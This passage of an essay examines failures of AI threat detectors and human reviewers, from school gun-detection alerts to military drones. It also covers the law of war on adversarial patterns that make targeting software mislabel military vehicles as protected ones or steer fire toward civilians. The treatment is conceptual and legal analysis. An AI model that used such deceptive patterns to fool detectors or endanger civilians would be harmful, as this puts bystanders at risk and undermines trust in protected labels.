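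On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot dead a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded another and killed himself. Omnilert's software did not detect his pistol, although nobody had attacked the software. A school district spokesman said he had been too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). The company's chief executive told CNN that the gun was not visible, in a report carried by ABC 17 News. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company* adds that the same camera raised an alert later, when police officers drew their guns. That alert shows the system was working, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the officers may have been both closer and easier to see.

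A guard who watches alongside the software may help less than it seems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people monitoring an automated system noticed more of its failures when it failed often. Even then, they noticed fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. Guards may therefore be least alert when a detector has worked well for months, which would help an adversary who has a pattern that defeats it.

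### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

The false alarm at Kenwood High School in October 2025 did not come from an attack either. Reviewers cancelled the alert, but police came anyway. The student told WMAR (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*) that about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him.

According to The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the alert, not the crisp packet. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. If the hand was the cause, training the detector on pictures of crisp packets would not do much to fix the problem.

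The inspector general also traced how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the later message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

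Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. If each recipient has an independent 95 per cent chance of seeing a cancellation in time, the chance that at least one misses it is:

1 − 0.95^15 = 54 per cent

With five recipients, it is 23 per cent. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that all recipients use the company's app instead of text messages.

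In war, a response can also give the enemy information. Ukrainian decoys already make Russian crews switch on radars and reveal their positions. The fake radio call near Pokrovsk worked similarly. According to War on the Rocks, the Ukrainians did not know who held the trench until Russian soldiers came out to check it.

The worst outcome is firing at the wrong target, which can happen even when nobody has deceived the system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, and that over-reliance on the automated system was one suspected cause.

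### Guards who stop believing the alerts

Designers of alarm systems usually fear misses more than false alarms, so they set thresholds low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting cry-wolf phenomenon, in which people respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms. An adversary could exploit this by causing false alarms for several nights before a real attack.

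The evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looking for dangers in road scenes ignored warning sounds whether these were mostly right or often wrong. The paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less as false alarms increased, and others in which they complied about equally. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

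Experiments also tend to show people real threats far more often than a guard sees them. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants searched for mines with an automated aid, and half the trials contained a mine. Both versions of the aid were right 83 per cent of the time, but they differed in their balance of misses and false alarms. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the error counts.

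| | Version with fewer false alarms | Version with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 trials without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 trials with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that were real | 87% | 79% |
| Share that would be real with a mine in 1 trial in 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.37% |

A guard who finds that fewer than one in 150 alerts are real has much more reason to stop believing them than a participant who finds that four in five are. Experiments like this may therefore underestimate how much guards come to distrust their system.

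### How people treat a machine's advice

Many armed forces rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. This can fail when reviewers rely too much on the software (automation bias) or reject advice they should have taken (algorithm aversion).

In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants acted as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

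Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. But they did not follow the robot blindly. Assuming that their first answers were just as accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed, the figures imply that they reversed about 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to 46 per cent.

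Holbrook and colleagues made the task confusing on purpose and did not try to model real military procedure. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the advice was random. A guard who can walk to the fence and look can more easily tell when the advice is wrong, but a drone crew searching far behind the front may not have that advantage.

Soldiers may behave differently from other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst.

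The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. The rates are 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public in the paper's text, but 14 and 23 per cent in its tables. Either way, the cadets' rate is roughly 60 per cent of the public's. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of better-judged trust and suggest that military education may help.

But the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the gap may reflect skill more than attitudes to machines.

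Cadets changed their answers more often when the advice came from an analyst or AI that had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent) than from one still in testing (4.6 per cent). That is sensible where errors are accidental, but tests on ordinary pictures are a poor guide to how a detector will handle a pattern computed to defeat it.

In a larger military study, *Black Box Warfare*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments and instead tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. They distrusted the recommendations less when the system provided explanations. Schneier (2026) reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*. Distrust can be just as deadly as too much trust, as in a 1988 case that Kahn and colleagues recall, when the combat system of the American warship USS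 Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

### What a reviewer can and cannot correct

The AI specialist Todd Humphreys told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a person can easily recognise Russian lorries despite their stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said that a human always authorises drone strikes. That check can prevent a strike on the wrong vehicle, but it does not help when the software misses a vehicle, particularly if one person supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags.

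A good replica deceives the human reviewer as well as the AI, so training reviewers to be more sceptical of AI would not help. Checking the footage against a second sensor, an earlier picture of the site or a report from someone nearby could help, if there is time.

If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour first gets a clear view of a vehicle from 500 metres away, its operator has 18 seconds before impact. An operator supervising six drones that all find something at once has 3 seconds for each. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot given a rapid list of targets by a drone might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly included in it. In 3 seconds, a reviewer may notice something as odd as a zebra-striped lorry, but has little time to check whether a plausible label is correct.

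### The drones over Poland

Decoys can also affect a country that is not at war. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that 21 drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9–10 September 2025, mostly from Belarus. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. The accounts cited here don't mention video detection software, but the incident shows that a government may have to respond before it knows what a drone carries.

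Investigators identified the drones from their wreckage. On 11 September, prosecutors said that at least three of those that fell in the Lublin region were Gerbera decoys, that others were polystyrene and that none carried explosives, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025). Two months later, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz told the newspaper Rzeczpospolita that an investigation had confirmed explosive charges in several of the drones, including supposed decoys, according to UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely real threat* (2025). The prosecutors had spoken only a day after the incursion, so they may not have examined all the wrecks. The number of harmless decoys therefore remains uncertain.

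The first explanation for a damaged house in Wyryki-Wola also changed. Michigan Public's *Poland says it shot down Russian drones that violated its airspace* (2025) attributed the damage to debris from a drone. A week later, Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025) cited Rzeczpospolita's report that a missile from an F-16 had hit it. The minister responsible for Poland's special services agreed that this was probably what happened, according to UNN's *House in Poland damaged not by Russian drone, but by Polish missile*. The impact tore through the roof and damaged a bedroom, but the retired couple who lived there were unhurt.

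These reports give no total cost for the response, which would include the fighters' flying hours, the damage to the house and the missiles. Each missile probably cost many times as much as a Gerbera. The response also caused political trouble for Tusk, who faced accusations of trying to cover up the missile's role, according to the Wikipedia article *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland*.

In *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland*, Bryjka and Wójtowicz (2025) report that Russian channels were blaming Ukraine while the incursion was still under way. They see this as part of an effort to shift responsibility and intimidate the West. Russia denied targeting Poland.

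Escalation is harder to control when a government does not know whether drones are armed. It might treat 21 unarmed drones as a test of its defences and armed ones as an attack. In this case, the public account of whether they were armed changed after two months, long after leaders had to choose their first response. Leaders who assume the drones are armed could widen a war over foam decoys, but too mild a response could encourage a more dangerous attack.

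### Lawful ruses and forbidden perfidy

The law of war allows most deception. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. Striped lorries and foam drones are normally lawful ruses too, because they do not imitate anything an enemy is legally required to spare.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means making an enemy believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, with intent to betray that belief. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) quotes the article's examples, which include pretending to surrender. The United States has not joined the protocol, and its military manual suggests that such deception may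 be lawful when the aim is to capture enemies.

A pattern computed to fool a detector could make it label a military lorry as a civilian bus, although any person would see a lorry. Since an army may not target a civilian bus, its software would not fire. Whether this deception is perfidy depends partly on whether a machine can be an enemy who "believes" something.

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik prefers to read Article 37 as referring to humans, because a machine only executes its programming. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false label. Kwik, Velenczei and Samuel White took a broader view in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, June 2026). They argue that software that holds fire because of a protected label has in effect relied on it, so exploiting that restraint to harm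 people is perfidy.

| Who decides not to fire | The lorry only drives past | Its crew then kills enemy soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who sees the picture | A ruse, since the operator sees a military lorry | Not perfidy, for the same reason |
| An operator who sees only the label "civilian bus" | No breach of Article 37, since the deception kills, injures or captures nobody | Probably perfidy, if the crew meant to exploit the label |
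| The software alone | No breach of Article 37, for the same reason | Perfidy on the 2026 reading, but not on the one Kwik preferred in 2024 |

Kwik calls a false claim to protection "simple perfidy" when no attack follows, and considers it undesirable because it weakens trust in genuine protection.

Intent is another difficulty, because the lorry's owner may have computed the pattern only to stop the detector from reporting a lorry. The patch by Thys and colleagues that produced the label "teddy bear" shows that such a search can end in a label nobody chose. The owner may not even find out, since they cannot see the output of the enemy's software. Kwik argues that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when the designer deliberately sought a protected label.

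### The danger to civilians

If the law allowed armies to exploit protected labels such as "bus" and "ambulance", armies would have a reason to build software that ignores those labels. The three lawyers describe a "compliance paradox" in which a system becomes easier to exploit the more faithfully it spares such vehicles. Software designed to distrust the labels would put passengers in real buses at risk.

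Retraining a detector to cope with unfamiliar paint can create a similar risk. If it learns to recognise military lorries in any colour, it might also report more civilian lorries, and Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that both kinds use. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not learn to report school buses as well.

A pattern could also direct fire towards civilians. Kwik imagines an army that makes an enemy's weapon classify handbags near a busy market as rifles, so that the weapon shoots at shoppers instead of soldiers. He argues that if the army could foresee the violence, it would be carrying out an attack through the enemy's weapon, even if it only wanted the enemy to waste ammunition. It would then have to take precautions to protect civilians and weigh the likely harm to them against the military gain.

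The Oslo Manual, an expert guide to the law of armed conflict, is less strict about foreseeable harm than Kwik would be. Under its comparable rule on hacking, a hacker who intends indiscriminate strikes takes over the attacker's duties, but one who merely foresees them may breach only more general duties of care. Kwik favors a stricter rule because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the pattern before it takes effect. He adds that the owner must still monitor the weapon and keep it reliable, whoever counts as the attacker.
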